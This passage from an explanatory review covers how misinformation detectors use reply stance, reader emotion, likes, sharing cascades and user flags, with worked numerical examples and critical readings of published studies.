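| Before reply 3 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0050 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 |
| Before reply 4 | 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Not at all | 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
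| Total | 0.0106 | 0.0006 |

The sequence is about 18 times more probable under the false-rumour model, so the verdict is "false". If the same replies arrive in reverse order (deny, deny, query, support), the totals are 0.0004 for the false-rumour model and 0.0006 for the true-rumour model, and the verdict changes to "true". Denials make up 50% of the replies in both threads, so counting could not distinguish them.

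The factor of 18 is a likelihood ratio. Choosing the more probable model makes sense if true and false rumours are about equally common, as they were in this study. If only one rumour in ten were false, the odds that this one was false would be about 2 to 1.

### What predicted labels cost

Dungs and colleagues tested the method on 173 rumours (81 true and 92 false) from five news events. They trained on four events and tested on the fifth. A second version of the model also used the time of each reply. They then repeated both tests with stance labels assigned by a classifier instead of by people.

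The published scores are for detecting true rumours, but fact-checkers mostly want to find false ones. The last two columns convert the published precision and recall into numbers of rumours.

| Method | Stance labels | F1 for true rumours | False rumours caught, of 92 | True rumours called false, of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages plus 33 other features | Human | 0.557 | 72 | 42 |
| Order of stances | Human | 0.756 | 71 | 19 |
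| Order of stances | Predicted | 0.738 | 50 | 9 |
| Order and time | Human | 0.804 | 57 | 3 |
| Order and time | Predicted | 0.794 | 53 | 2 |

With human labels, the order-only model catches about as many false rumours as the model that uses percentages, with fewer than half the false alarms. With predicted labels, its accuracy falls from 77% to 71% and it catches 50 false rumours instead of 71, though its F1 drops only from 0.756 to 0.738. The version that includes times loses less accuracy, falling from 78% to 76%. With either kind of label, this version misses more than a third of the false rumours, but nearly all the rumours it calls false are false, which would suit a fact-checker with little time.

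The loss would probably be greater on new rumours. The 173 rumours overlap with the RumourEval data, on which the stance classifier's developers had tested it, and Dungs and colleagues expect it to do worse on unfamiliar material. Some of the success may also be luck, because there were so few rumours and they kept the best model after trying up to 15 hidden states with 100 random starting points for each.

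Lillie and Middelboe (2019), in *Danish Stance Classification and Rumour Resolution*, labelled Danish Reddit threads and used the same kind of model on the stances alone. Its accuracy was 0.82 with stance data from another language and platform, and 0.83 with only Danish data. A sequence of stances contains no words, so unlike a list of phrases, it can carry over between languages.

The order of replies is probably informative because opinion shifts as evidence comes in. Jamialahmadi, Sahebi and colleagues (2022) report in *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* that denials overtake the early support for a false rumour once someone has posted evidence against it. The models may therefore be partly detecting that readers have already seen this evidence. That is useful to a checker who hasn't seen it, but it is not an early warning. When Dungs and colleagues gave the order-only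 model just the first five tweets of each rumour, its F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.524, and the F1 of the version that also used tweet times fell from 0.804 to 0.618.

### Better labels from language models

If poor labels are the weak point, a better stance classifier should help. The clearest improvement came from language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. When the organisers of RumourEval 2019 ran the 2017 winner's stance system on the new test, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.493. The 2019 winner scored 0.619 by applying GPT, an early OpenAI model, to each post together with the earlier ones in its thread. The runner-up scored 0.607 with several versions of Google's BERT.

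Later classifiers kept this approach, including one that Ma and colleagues trained on vaccine tweets. By 2026, researchers were using language models such as Gemma 3 and Claude to judge the purpose or sincerity of messages to Grok, a task similar to judging stance. Language models need less training on hand-labelled replies and may have the background knowledge needed to recognise many denials.

A better stance classifier does not necessarily give better verdicts. The team that won the 2019 stance task came fourth in the veracity task, with a score of 0.253, and the winner of the veracity task came third in stance. Gorrell and colleagues concluded that using the earlier posts was important for classifying stance, while predicting veracity depended more on combining many kinds of features.

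Another option is to train one network to predict both the stance of replies and the veracity of the rumour, as Kochkina and two colleagues proposed in 2018. The 2019 data has 8,574 stance labels but only 446 verdicts on rumours, and a network trained on both tasks can use what it learns from the replies when it predicts veracity. It can also assess the rumour without first assigning a single label to each ambiguous reply.

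### Models that need no stance labels

Some systems skip the labels and learn directly from the text of the comments. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, designed one that also points to the comments behind its verdict. It works in four steps:

1. It turns each sentence of an article, and each comment about the article, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares every sentence with every comment to find pairs that concern the same thing.
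3. It gives each sentence and each comment a weight, known as attention. Training raises the weights of the pairs that help to predict whether an article is fake.
4. It combines the weighted sentences and comments and predicts "fake" or "true".

To train dEFEND, only a verdict on each article is needed. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) describes an article which said that the United States had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians, including relatives of government officials. The comment to which dEFEND gave the most weight objected that the president does not have the power to grant citizenship. A stance label would record only that this comment was a denial, whereas dEFEND links it to the sentence it disputes, which gives a fact-checker a place to start.

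Shu and colleagues tested dEFEND on 145 true and 270 fake articles that PolitiFact and other fact-checkers had judged, with 89,999 comments from Twitter. It had an accuracy of about 0.9 and an F1 of about 0.92. Since 65% of the articles were fake, always answering "fake" would have given an accuracy of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.79. The scores fell when the researchers removed the comments, so the comments added something that the model could not get from the article. The scores also fell without the article's text or the step that compares the text with the comments.

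This was a favourable test, because the articles averaged more than 200 comments each. If some of those comments came after the fact-checks, they may have just repeated the verdict. The weights also need cautious reading. In the citizenship example, a relevant comment about payoffs had a weight of 0.0086, only slightly above the 0.0080 of an unrelated one. A high weight means that a comment was useful for the prediction, and a comment that agreed with a false sentence could be useful too. Still, crowd workers rated the comments that dEFEND ranked highest as better explanations than those chosen by earlier methods.

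### An audience that agrees

Stance methods also depend on somebody objecting. In *Scalable AI-Driven Analytics for User Engagement and Stance Detection on Social Media*, Seneviratne, Ikram and colleagues (2026) collected about seven million comments on nearly 50,000 YouTube videos about conspiracy theories. They had no labelled comments to train on, so they combined clues: explicit agreement or disagreement, similarity to the video's topic, short lists of the theory's main claims, and signs such as negation. They also compared each reply with its parent comment, so a reply that contradicted a supporter counted as opposition to the theory.

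The system classified 87.4% of comments on QAnon videos and 68% of those on other conspiracy videos as supporting the theory. It was poor at recognising opposition. In a hand-labelled sample of 192 comments from the other videos, 12 opposed the theory. The system labelled about 33 as opposed, of which four were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.18 for opposition. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but labelling every comment as supportive would have been 94% accurate. On QAnon videos, its F1 score for opposition was 0.37.

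These figures are no better than those of the older Twitter systems, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Better software would solve only part of the problem, because human annotators also found few objections. They judged that 180 of the 192 comments in that sample favoured the theory. Even a detector that labelled every comment correctly would count only about 6% as denials and treat these videos as uncontroversial.

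## The sentiment and emotion of replies

Readers who believe a false story won't deny it, but it may still frighten them or make them angry. Some detectors therefore measure the feeling in replies, either as sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) or as emotion (usually six or eight finer categories, such as anger, joy and surprise). *C3T* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how sentiment changes between a comment and its reply, distinguishes both sentiment and emotion from stance.

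### Scoring a reply

The older way to score a reply is to look up its words in a list. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, used one from the National Research Council Canada that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions. For each reply they calculated what fraction of the words related to each emotion. (Their study is better known for its finding that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones.)

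A simple count would treat "not joyful" as joy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection*, deal with this by checking the two words before each listed word:

score = negation × degree / number of words in the text

In "I am not very joyful today", "not" has the value −1, "very" has the value 2 and the text has six words, so the score for joy is −1 × 2 / 6 = −1/3. The rule makes "very" double the negative value, although most people would mean something milder by "not very joyful" than by "not joyful".

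A trained model instead learns from labelled examples and gives a probability for each emotion. Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers against annotators' labels for 100 English and 100 Chinese texts, and the English classifier was right 87% of the time and the Chinese one 83%. But *Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that EmoLLM, a language model tuned to recognise emotion, often mistook sarcasm for joy.

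### Combining the scores

A thread may have hundreds of replies, but a detector needs them reduced to a fixed set of numbers. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one post and two comments. The last two rows show the gap between the writer's emotion and the readers', calculated with their formula.

| | Angry | Disgusted | Happy | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Comment 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
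| Comment 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of comments | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum of comments | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Post minus average | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Post minus maximum | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The post is unemotional and the readers are angry, so the gap for anger is a large negative number. If the writer and readers felt the same, the gap for every emotion would be near zero.

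Average sentiment can hide disagreement, since a thread split between delight and fury may have the same average as an indifferent one. A measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, would distinguish the two. The maximum also preserves strong reactions, but a single furious reader can determine it.

Researchers can measure change over time by dividing a thread into stages and comparing them, or by calculating how fast each emotion accumulates. Xing and colleagues used the second method on the PHEME collection and found that fear and sadness accumulated faster under rumours, and anger and disgust under ordinary news.

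### Feelings under true and false stories

Vosoughi and colleagues collected about 126,000 retweet chains of stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged, and compared replies to the true stories with replies to the false ones. They measured each difference between the two sets of replies with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

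| Emotion | Stronger in replies to | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False stories | 0.205 |
| Disgust | False stories | 0.102 |
| Joy | True stories | 0.061 |
| Trust | True stories | 0.060 |
| Anticipation | True stories | 0.038 |
| Sadness | True stories | 0.037 |

The statistic is also an upper limit on the gap between the share of replies to false stories that a cut-off can flag and the share of replies to true stories that it flags. For surprise, the limit is 20.5 percentage points, so a cut-off that flagged 60% of replies to false stories would also flag at least 39.5% of replies to true ones. For sadness, the limit is under four points. These differences are statistically significant because the dataset is enormous, but most are too small to help a checker.

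Surprise is the most plausible signal. The same study found that false stories differed more than true ones did from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, so readers had some reason to be surprised. In a causal analysis, Xing and colleagues found that surprise was the only emotion directly linked to whether a thread was about a rumour. Their analysis also produced some odd links, such as sadness leading to joy, which they attribute partly to misread sarcasm.

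*Exploring agent interaction patterns in the comment sections* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared 235 fake Reddit posts with 659 real ones, labelled using verdicts from fact-checking sites. The posts had about 137,000 comments in total. Fake posts had a larger share of negative comments, with more anger and disgust, while real posts had more neutral and positive comments and more joy. However, the sentiment model classifies doubt and disapproval as negative, so part of the difference may come from readers denying the claim.

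Zhu and colleagues divided each thread into five equal parts and found that the first fifth of the comments already had roughly the same mix of sentiments as the rest. A detector could therefore get most of the useful sentiment data from the first 40 comments in a thread that ends with 200. But the mix may be stable because later readers adopt the mood of earlier ones. Under fake posts, 65% of the replies to negative comments were negative, compared with 51% when the researchers shuffled the sentiments at random.

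Some of the anger may also come from readers who already know that a story is false. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) compared 2.2 million direct replies to 1,841 posts on X, written before and after a Community Note became visible on each post. The analysis controlled for the post's age and the emotions it expressed. After the note appeared, anger in replies rose by 13.2%, disgust by 4.7% and negative sentiment by 7.3%. Before it appeared, the emotions in replies showed no significant trend.

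This matters for any dataset that includes replies written after a correction. Vosoughi and colleagues found their stories by searching for replies that linked to fact-checking sites, so some of the disgust they measured may have come after such a link was posted. A detector trained on complete threads could learn to recognise the anger that follows a correction and then find much less of it in a new thread. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, the typical note took about a day to appear, and an average of 82% of a post's replies came before it.

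### Bad news and false news

Xing and colleagues rated replies from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). In all three of their datasets, replies to rumours were more negative on average than replies to other news. In PHEME, the averages were −0.33 for rumours and −0.26 for other news. But among the PHEME rumours, replies to true ones were more negative (−0.35) than replies to false ones (−0.20). In the other two datasets, replies to false rumours were slightly more negative, by 0.01 and 0.06.

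The subjects of the rumours probably explain the PHEME result. Many concern shootings, a siege and a plane crash, and people respond to accurate reports of deaths with grief and anger. Four invented replies show how feeling and stance can differ. Three answer a false report that a hospital is closing its children's ward, and one answers a true report that a local teacher has died.

| Reply | Report | Sentiment | Stance | Warning from negative sentiment? |
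|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shame on them! Where will our kids go now?" | False | Negative | Support | Yes |
| "The hospital says the ward is staying open." | False | Neutral | Deny | No |
| "Heartbroken. She taught both my girls." | True | Negative | Support | Yes |
| "Oh wonderful, another brilliant scoop from this page." | False | Positive in wording | Deny | No |

Using negative sentiment as a warning sign correctly flags only the first reply, whose writer believes the false report. It misses the replies from both readers who reject the report and raises a false alarm over the teacher's death.

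A detector that used sentiment alone would rank posts by how upset their readers were. It would send checkers many accurate reports of disasters and few pleasant falsehoods, such as news of a miracle cure. A post's wording can also affect the ranking. CHATR Lab at the University of California, Davis, studied 49,270 Facebook posts by American fact-checkers. More emotional posts were associated with more negative public sentiment towards the person or subject being checked, even when the fact-checkers had found the information true.

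### What dual emotion adds

Zhang and colleagues use "dual emotion" to mean the emotions of both a post's writer and its readers. They give two examples of fake news from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In one, the writer reports a massacre during a house demolition, and both the writer and the readers are angry at the supposed killers and the government. In the other, the writer celebrates the resignation of Japan's prime minister, and readers angrily tell the writer not to believe rumours. Average anger is high in both threads, but the writer's and readers' emotions differ widely only in the second, where the difference reflects the readers' disbelief.

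The researchers added the emotion scores, averages, maximums and gaps to existing detectors. The table shows macro-F1 before and after this addition. The last column gives results for detectors trained on older posts and tested on newer ones.

| Detector | Already used comments? | Weibo-16 | Weibo-20 | Weibo-20, newer posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | No | 0.807 → 0.826 | 0.839 → 0.855 | 0.680 → 0.701 |
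| BERT | No | 0.824 → 0.867 | 0.900 → 0.915 | 0.722 → 0.734 |
| HSA-BLSTM | Yes | 0.849 → 0.908 | 0.913 → 0.932 | 0.776 → 0.805 |

HSA-BLSTM provides the fairest comparison because the other two detectors were given the comments and the emotion scores at the same time. On Weibo-20, the emotion scores helped it classify about 24 more of the 1,274 posts correctly. This gain is real but much smaller than the loss from moving to newer posts, which lowered the improved detector's score from 0.932 to 0.805.

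The readers' emotions were more useful than the writer's. Used alone on Weibo-20, the writer's emotion gave a macro-F1 of 0.573 and the readers' gave 0.754. Some of this advantage may not come from emotion, because the features also include counts of question marks, negations and pronouns. On Weibo-16, removing the feature group that covers these counts, exclamation marks and emoticons lowered the score from 0.728 to 0.653, while removing the emotion classifier's output lowered it only to 0.679. Question marks and negations can signal doubt, so the method probably overlaps with a search for sceptical comments.

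The patterns also differed between languages. In the Chinese data, fake posts more often had a happy or neutral writer and angry or disgusted readers. In the English data, from RumourEval 2019, fake posts more often had a joyful writer and joyful readers. A rule learned from one dataset could easily fail on the other.

### Believers and debunkers

A newer model, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *SARC*, tries to separate readers who are angry about the events in a story from those who are angry that someone made it up. Wang and colleagues call the first group "blind followers" and the second "rumor debunkers". Since no dataset labels readers this way, the model forms the groups itself:

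1. It turns the text of each comment into a list of numbers and adds a sentiment score (negative, neutral or positive).
2. It compares each comment with three group centres and assigns it partly to each, with more weight on the closest.
3. It adds up the comments in each group according to those weights.
4. It combines the three totals with the text of the post and predicts whether the post is fake.

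Training adjusts the groups and the prediction together. On Weibo-comp, a collection of 6,444 posts, SARC's accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.903 for HSA-BLSTM with dual emotion. Wang and colleagues then removed one part of SARC at a time.

| Version | Accuracy, Weibo-comp | Macro-F1, RumourEval 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.969 | 0.357 |
| Without sentiment | 0.965 | 0.310 |
| Without reader groups | 0.949 | 0.293 |
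| Without the text of the post | 0.889 | 0.293 |

Removing sentiment led to about five fewer correct verdicts on the roughly 1,290 Weibo test posts. The drop looks larger on RumourEval, but that test had only about 89 rumours, so a few changed answers could account for it. Sentiment seems to add little when a model already has the text of the comments.

One of the three groups was eight times as common under fake posts as under real ones. Its most frequent words included "fake", "rumor" and "debunk", so it largely matched the informal flag. The ratio would probably be lower for new posts, because the count included comments from the training data, where the model had used the verdicts to form its groups.

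### Reaction buttons

In February 2016, Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions to its "like" button. Researchers soon used these reactions as emotion labels, as in *Distant supervision for emotion detection using Facebook reactions* (2016), which needed no annotators. But most people who react may only click "like". In one example from that paper, a post had 5,073 reactions, of which 4,483 were likes, 284 were "sad" and 170 were "angry".

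A reaction click is even more ambiguous than a comment because it doesn't show what the reader is reacting to. A reader who clicks "angry" may be angry at the event or at the person who posted about it, and one who clicks "haha" may think that a claim is ridiculous or that its subject deserves to suffer. *Are You Misinformed?* (2022), a study of false Covid stories in Bengali, kept "haha" separate from positive and negative reactions.

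Laughter also depends on the audience. *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) examined reactions to 17,395 Facebook news posts about other people's misfortunes. "Haha" made up 34.0% of reactions to posts from right-leaning outlets and 8.7% of reactions to posts from left-leaning ones. Its share was 22.3% in the United States and 10.5% in the United Kingdom. A detector that treated laughter as disbelief would flag some outlets far more often than others because of who follows them.

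According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers consider the relationship between misinformation outrage and the sharing of content*, McLoughlin and colleagues found that links from misinformation sources drew more "angry" reactions than links from trustworthy ones. But they classified the links by the quality of the source, and used individually fact-checked headlines only in separate experiments about what people would share. The source labels are rough, since ScienceBlog's *How digital outrage helps misinformation go viral* reports that only 0.65% of links from misinformation sources were flagged for fact-checking, against 0.08% from trustworthy ones. The study therefore supports using anger to find dubious sources, but it doesn't establish that anger can show which of their articles are false.

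Facebook's ranking may also have inflated the counts. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported, based on internal documents, that starting in 2017 the ranking algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the value of a like. A post that made people angry could therefore reach more people, who could add more angry reactions. Dividing by the total number of reactions removes the effect of a larger audience but can't correct for an algorithm that shows a post to the people most likely to be angry.

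## Likes, shares, reports and the timing of engagement

The names of everyone who liked a post can reveal much more about it than a single like can. Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, used only those names to sort Facebook posts into hoaxes and non-hoaxes. Because the method reads no text, it can work in any language and on photos and videos.

The researchers collected every public post from 32 Facebook pages in the second half of 2016. Fourteen of the pages were about conspiracy theories and 18 were about science. The 15,500 posts had about 2.4 million likes from 909,236 users. The researchers counted every post on a conspiracy page as a hoax and every post on a science page as reliable, without checking the posts individually. By this count, 57.6% of the posts were hoaxes.

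Their first method, logistic regression, learns a weight for each user. The weight is positive for someone who mostly likes science posts and negative for someone who mostly likes conspiracy posts. Let y be the sum of the weights of everyone who liked a post. Then:

probability that the post is reliable = 1 / (1 + e^−y)

If three people with weights of −1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 like a post, y is −1.5 and the probability is 18%. This method provides no information about users who liked none of the training posts. That is a serious gap, since 69% of the users had liked only one post in the whole collection.

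The second method passes information back and forth between posts and users. Every user and every unlabelled post has a "good" count and a "bad" count, which both start at about 5, and a score:

score = (good − bad) / (good + bad)

1. Science posts in the training set get a score of 1 and conspiracy posts get −1.
2. Each user's counts grow by the scores of the posts they liked. Someone who liked three of the labelled conspiracy posts has counts of 5 and 8, and a score of −0.23.
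3. Each unlabelled post's counts grow by the scores of the users who liked it. Ten likes from users like this one raise the bad count to 7.3 and give the post a score of −0.19.
4. The second and third steps repeat until they have run five times. A person who liked only that unlabelled post now gets a slightly negative score too.
5. Posts with negative scores count as hoaxes.

With labels for about 80 posts, this method classified the rest with 99.4% accuracy. With 15 labels, its accuracy was still about 80%.

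### Recognising the audience

The two kinds of page had largely separate audiences. Among users with at least two likes, 74.7% had liked only conspiracy posts, 20.3% only science posts and 5% both. A model could therefore score well by recognising a page's regular readers, whether or not a particular post was false, which researchers call shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular collection of fake and real news articles, raises the suspicion that text classifiers with accuracies above 0.99 also rely on shortcuts.

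Tacchini and colleagues tested their methods on the 14,139 users who had liked both kinds of post, and on the 10,520 posts those users had liked. Logistic regression did slightly better than the other method. Its accuracy was 91.6% when trained on 10% of the posts, but only 56% when trained on 0.1%. So likes from a mixed audience are still informative, but a detector needs far more labelled posts to use them.

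This test was unusually hard in one respect, because about a third of the users had liked exactly one post of each kind. If one of those two posts was in the training set, its label pointed to the wrong answer for the other. But the test was also lenient, because someone who had liked 50 conspiracy posts and one science post still counted as part of the mixed audience.

In another test, the researchers trained both methods on posts from half of the pages and classified posts from the other half. The second method was 99.3% accurate, compared with 71.6% for logistic regression. The second method did so well because conspiracy pages share many readers, which makes a new one easy to recognise.

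None of these tests can show that the models detect falsehood, because every post was labelled according to the kind of page it came from. A model given only the kind of page would have been 100% accurate. Vosoughi and colleagues objected to similar comparisons, including the one in the study that supplied the list of pages, because scientific and conspiracy stories can each be true or false. A better test would use true and false posts from the same pages.

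A post's audience may still be a clue to its accuracy. In *Collective attention in the age of (mis)information*, Mocanu, Rossi and colleagues (2014) studied 50 Italian Facebook pages and then looked at who had liked 2,788 invented posts from a satirical page. One post announced that the Senate had voted 134 billion euros to help politicians find jobs if they lost an election. Among the 1,279 likers who clearly preferred one type of page, the largest group preferred pages that published unsubstantiated claims. Like a source's reputation, a post's audience can help checkers decide where to look.

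### Readers without a history

In *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a detector loses when it has no record of the people in a thread. They used Fakeddit, a collection of posts from 22 Reddit forums. Their model combined the text of posts and comments with a numerical profile of each user, based on whom that user had replied to. They trained it on older posts and tested it on newer ones, as a platform would have to do.

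The table shows the accuracy of three types of neural network, grouped by how many of the people in a thread also appeared in the training data.

| People already in the training data | Test posts | Text only | Text and user profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31,327 | 83–86% | 93% |
| Some, up to half | 63,915 | 78–83% | 89–90% |
| None | 21,397 | 66–69% | 63–69% |

User profiles helped considerably when the model had seen most of the users before, but not when it had seen none of them. Checkers most need help with posts in the second group, because about 41% of them were fake, compared with 26% of all test posts. Some of the gain in the other groups may come from the model recognising a post's forum.

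Karnam and colleagues partly solved the problem by giving each new user the average profile of known users who had written similar comments under similar posts. This raised accuracy in the last group to 72–76%. But the substitute profile is based on text, so the detector again depends on what the comments say.

### The shape and speed of sharing

Other detectors ignore who shared a story and look at how it spread. A post and all the shares that descend from it form a cascade. Suppose Ana posts a story and Ben, Carla and Dev each share it from her. Ed then shares it from Ben, and Fay shares it from Ed. Vosoughi and colleagues used four measures of such a cascade:

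- Size is the number of people involved, here six.
- Depth is the number of steps from the first post to the most distant share, here three (Ana to Ben to Ed to Fay).
- Maximum breadth is the largest number of people at any one step, here also three.
- Structural virality is high when a story passes from person to person and low when everyone shares it from one source. A common version is the average number of steps between two people in the cascade. This is 2.1 here, and it would be 1.7 if all five had shared the story directly from Ana.

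On Twitter, false stories scored higher on all four measures. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The researchers also found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after accounting for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

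These results come from stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, and fact-checkers may prefer falsehoods that are already spreading widely. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had three students judge 13,240 other cascades, and false stories again spread further. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the best separation of true from false stories that any cut-off can achieve, was 0.139 for depth and for breadth, 0.131 for size and 0.066 for structural virality.

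The differences are greatest among the few largest cascades, so a detector can't measure them until a story has already reached thousands of people. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that false rumours on Twitter lasted 150 hours on average and true ones 72 hours, but a cascade's lifetime is also unknown until it ends. Tacchini and colleagues cite research that found many hoaxes spread fastest in their first two hours.

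The pattern also varies between platforms. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours, in which Friggeri and colleagues found that true and false rumours spread to similar depths and that true ones had more shares per rumour. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that study inconclusive because it was smaller than their own and predated the rise of false news after 2013. On the Italian pages, Mocanu and colleagues found that users' activity and the time between the first and last comment were nearly the same for unsubstantiated claims and mainstream news.

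### Cascades of equal size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because they contain more shares, so false stories might have an unusual shape only because more people share them. Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, using the Twitter data from Vosoughi and colleagues. They selected sets of true and false cascades with identical sizes and compared their structures again.

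Almost all of the structural difference disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared cascades of equal size. Their method can find real differences, because when they applied it to petitions, videos, pictures and news stories, those cascades still had different shapes.

In his slides for *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains the result with a simple model from epidemiology, in which each person who has a story may pass it on and eventually stops doing so. In any cascade of four people, three receive the story from someone else and all four eventually stop spreading it. A more infectious story makes large cascades more likely. But among cascades of four people, infectiousness doesn't affect who passes the story to whom, so it doesn't change how likely each shape is. False news may therefore spread in the same way as true news and simply be more infectious.

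A detector can still use mostly the size of a cascade. If a true story and a false one have each been shared 500 times, the shape of their cascades will hardly help to tell them apart. Size is a poor substitute for shape, since accurate stories about famous people also spread widely. Speed may also depend partly on size, although Juul puts a question mark beside it in his list of features that grow with size.

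Newer methods have found only a little more information in a cascade's shape. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) describes each cascade with 35 measures based on eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how the parts of a network connect. A classifier using only these measures was 59.4% accurate on Weibo posts, compared with 47.9% for random guessing. Simpler measures such as depth and size did about as well, at 59.7%. On Twitter16, an older collection, the classifier was 33.6% accurate with the new measures, compared with 23.0% for random guessing.

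Cai and Zafarani also found that in small Weibo cascades, fake news had more highly connected hubs, where many people share a story from one person, while in large cascades real news did. A rule about hubs learned from small cascades would therefore give wrong answers for large ones.

The shape is also hard to measure, because platforms often credit every share to the original poster. If Fay's share appears to come from Ana, researchers have to guess that she saw the story through Ed. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compared methods of guessing. The choice of method changed the distribution of structural virality by as much as 0.22 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. That is over three times the gap of 0.066 between true and false stories in the students' sample, although the two figures come from different data.

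### Reports as votes of unequal worth

A user report is a more direct signal than a share, because the person who reports a story as false is judging its accuracy. The Detective algorithm from *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* decides how far to trust each user by estimating how often they flag false items and how often they flag true ones. The ratio of these two rates is the likelihood ratio of that user's flag. If a user sees an item and doesn't flag it, the algorithm treats that as evidence too.

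| User | Flags false items | Flags true items | A flag multiplies the odds of falsity by | No flag multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 9 |
| Careful, but rarely checks | 0.6% | 0.1% | 6 | 0.995 |

If 10% of items are false, the odds that an item is false start at 1 to 9. Flags from two careful users multiply those odds by 36, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If three other careful users saw the item and did not flag it, the odds fall to about 0.35 to 1, or 26%. Flags from users who flag at random don't change the odds, however many there are. A hostile user's flag lowers the probability, so a user who reliably flags the wrong items is as informative as one who reliably flags the right ones.

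The last row is probably the most realistic. Most people who scroll past a post haven't checked it, so it means almost nothing when one of them doesn't flag it. But if 1,000 such people saw an item and none flagged it, the odds would fall by a factor of about 150. This assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't.

Detective learns the two rates from expert verdicts. If a user saw ten items that experts judged false and ten that they judged true, and flagged six of the false ones and one of the true ones, the best estimates are 60% and 10%. Twenty verdicts leave a lot of uncertainty, so each day the algorithm draws a random value for each rate from the range that fits the user's record, and ranks the items as if those values were correct.

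Suppose one user is known to be slightly better than chance, and another may be either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that relied only on its best estimates could follow the first user forever and never learn which kind the second one was. Random draws prevent this because the algorithm sometimes treats the second user as an expert and sends that user's flagged items for review, and the verdicts show whether the user was right.

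The ranking also multiplies the chance that an item is false by the number of people who have yet to see it. An item with an 80% chance of being false and 100 viewers still to come has a value of 80. One with a 30% chance and 1,000 viewers to come has a value of 300, so the expert reviews it first. An expert who used this ranking would review more true items than one who looked only at probabilities, but would protect more people.

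In simulations, Detective performed almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that had been given the list of false items, and it remained effective even when most users were hostile. The network of 4,039 Facebook users was real, but the news, its spread and all the flags were artificial. The users were divided into three equal groups that were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and these rates never changed. Real users, however, could earn a good record on easy items and then use it to promote a lie.

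Users who report accurately may also be scarce. The Detective paper cites a study of reports about fake accounts on LinkedIn, which found that only a small number of people were consistently accurate. If the same is true of news, a few users would supply most of the useful reports, and many false items would never reach any of them.

### Replies, likes and missing dislikes

Twitter users informally judge a post to be bad if it has far more replies than likes or retweets. According to Know Your Meme's *The Ratio / Ratioed*, people began to notice this pattern in unpopular tweets in early 2017. An early example was a tweet by the congressman Jason Chaffetz with 701 replies, 108 likes and 23 retweets, or about 6.5 replies per like. The reasoning is that people who agree usually click a button, while people who object have to write something.

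Researchers have defined the ratio in several ways. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?*, used:

(quote tweets + replies − retweets) / (quote tweets + replies + retweets)

The result ranges from −1, when people only retweet, to 1, when they only reply or quote. The Chaffetz tweet scores 0.94 if quote tweets are left out. *Ratioing the President* (2020), a study of responses to Barack Obama and Donald Trump, compared retweets with replies. It left out likes because their number was often stable, while the numbers of retweets and replies varied with the public's response to a particular tweet.

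The evidence that a high ratio indicates falsehood is weak. Both studies examined reactions to politicians, and a politician can receive thousands of hostile replies for accurately announcing an unpopular policy. *Ratioing the President* also reports that Republican senators tended to attract more replies, and Democratic senators more retweets and likes. A detector based on the ratio would therefore flag Republicans more often, even if their posts were just as accurate.

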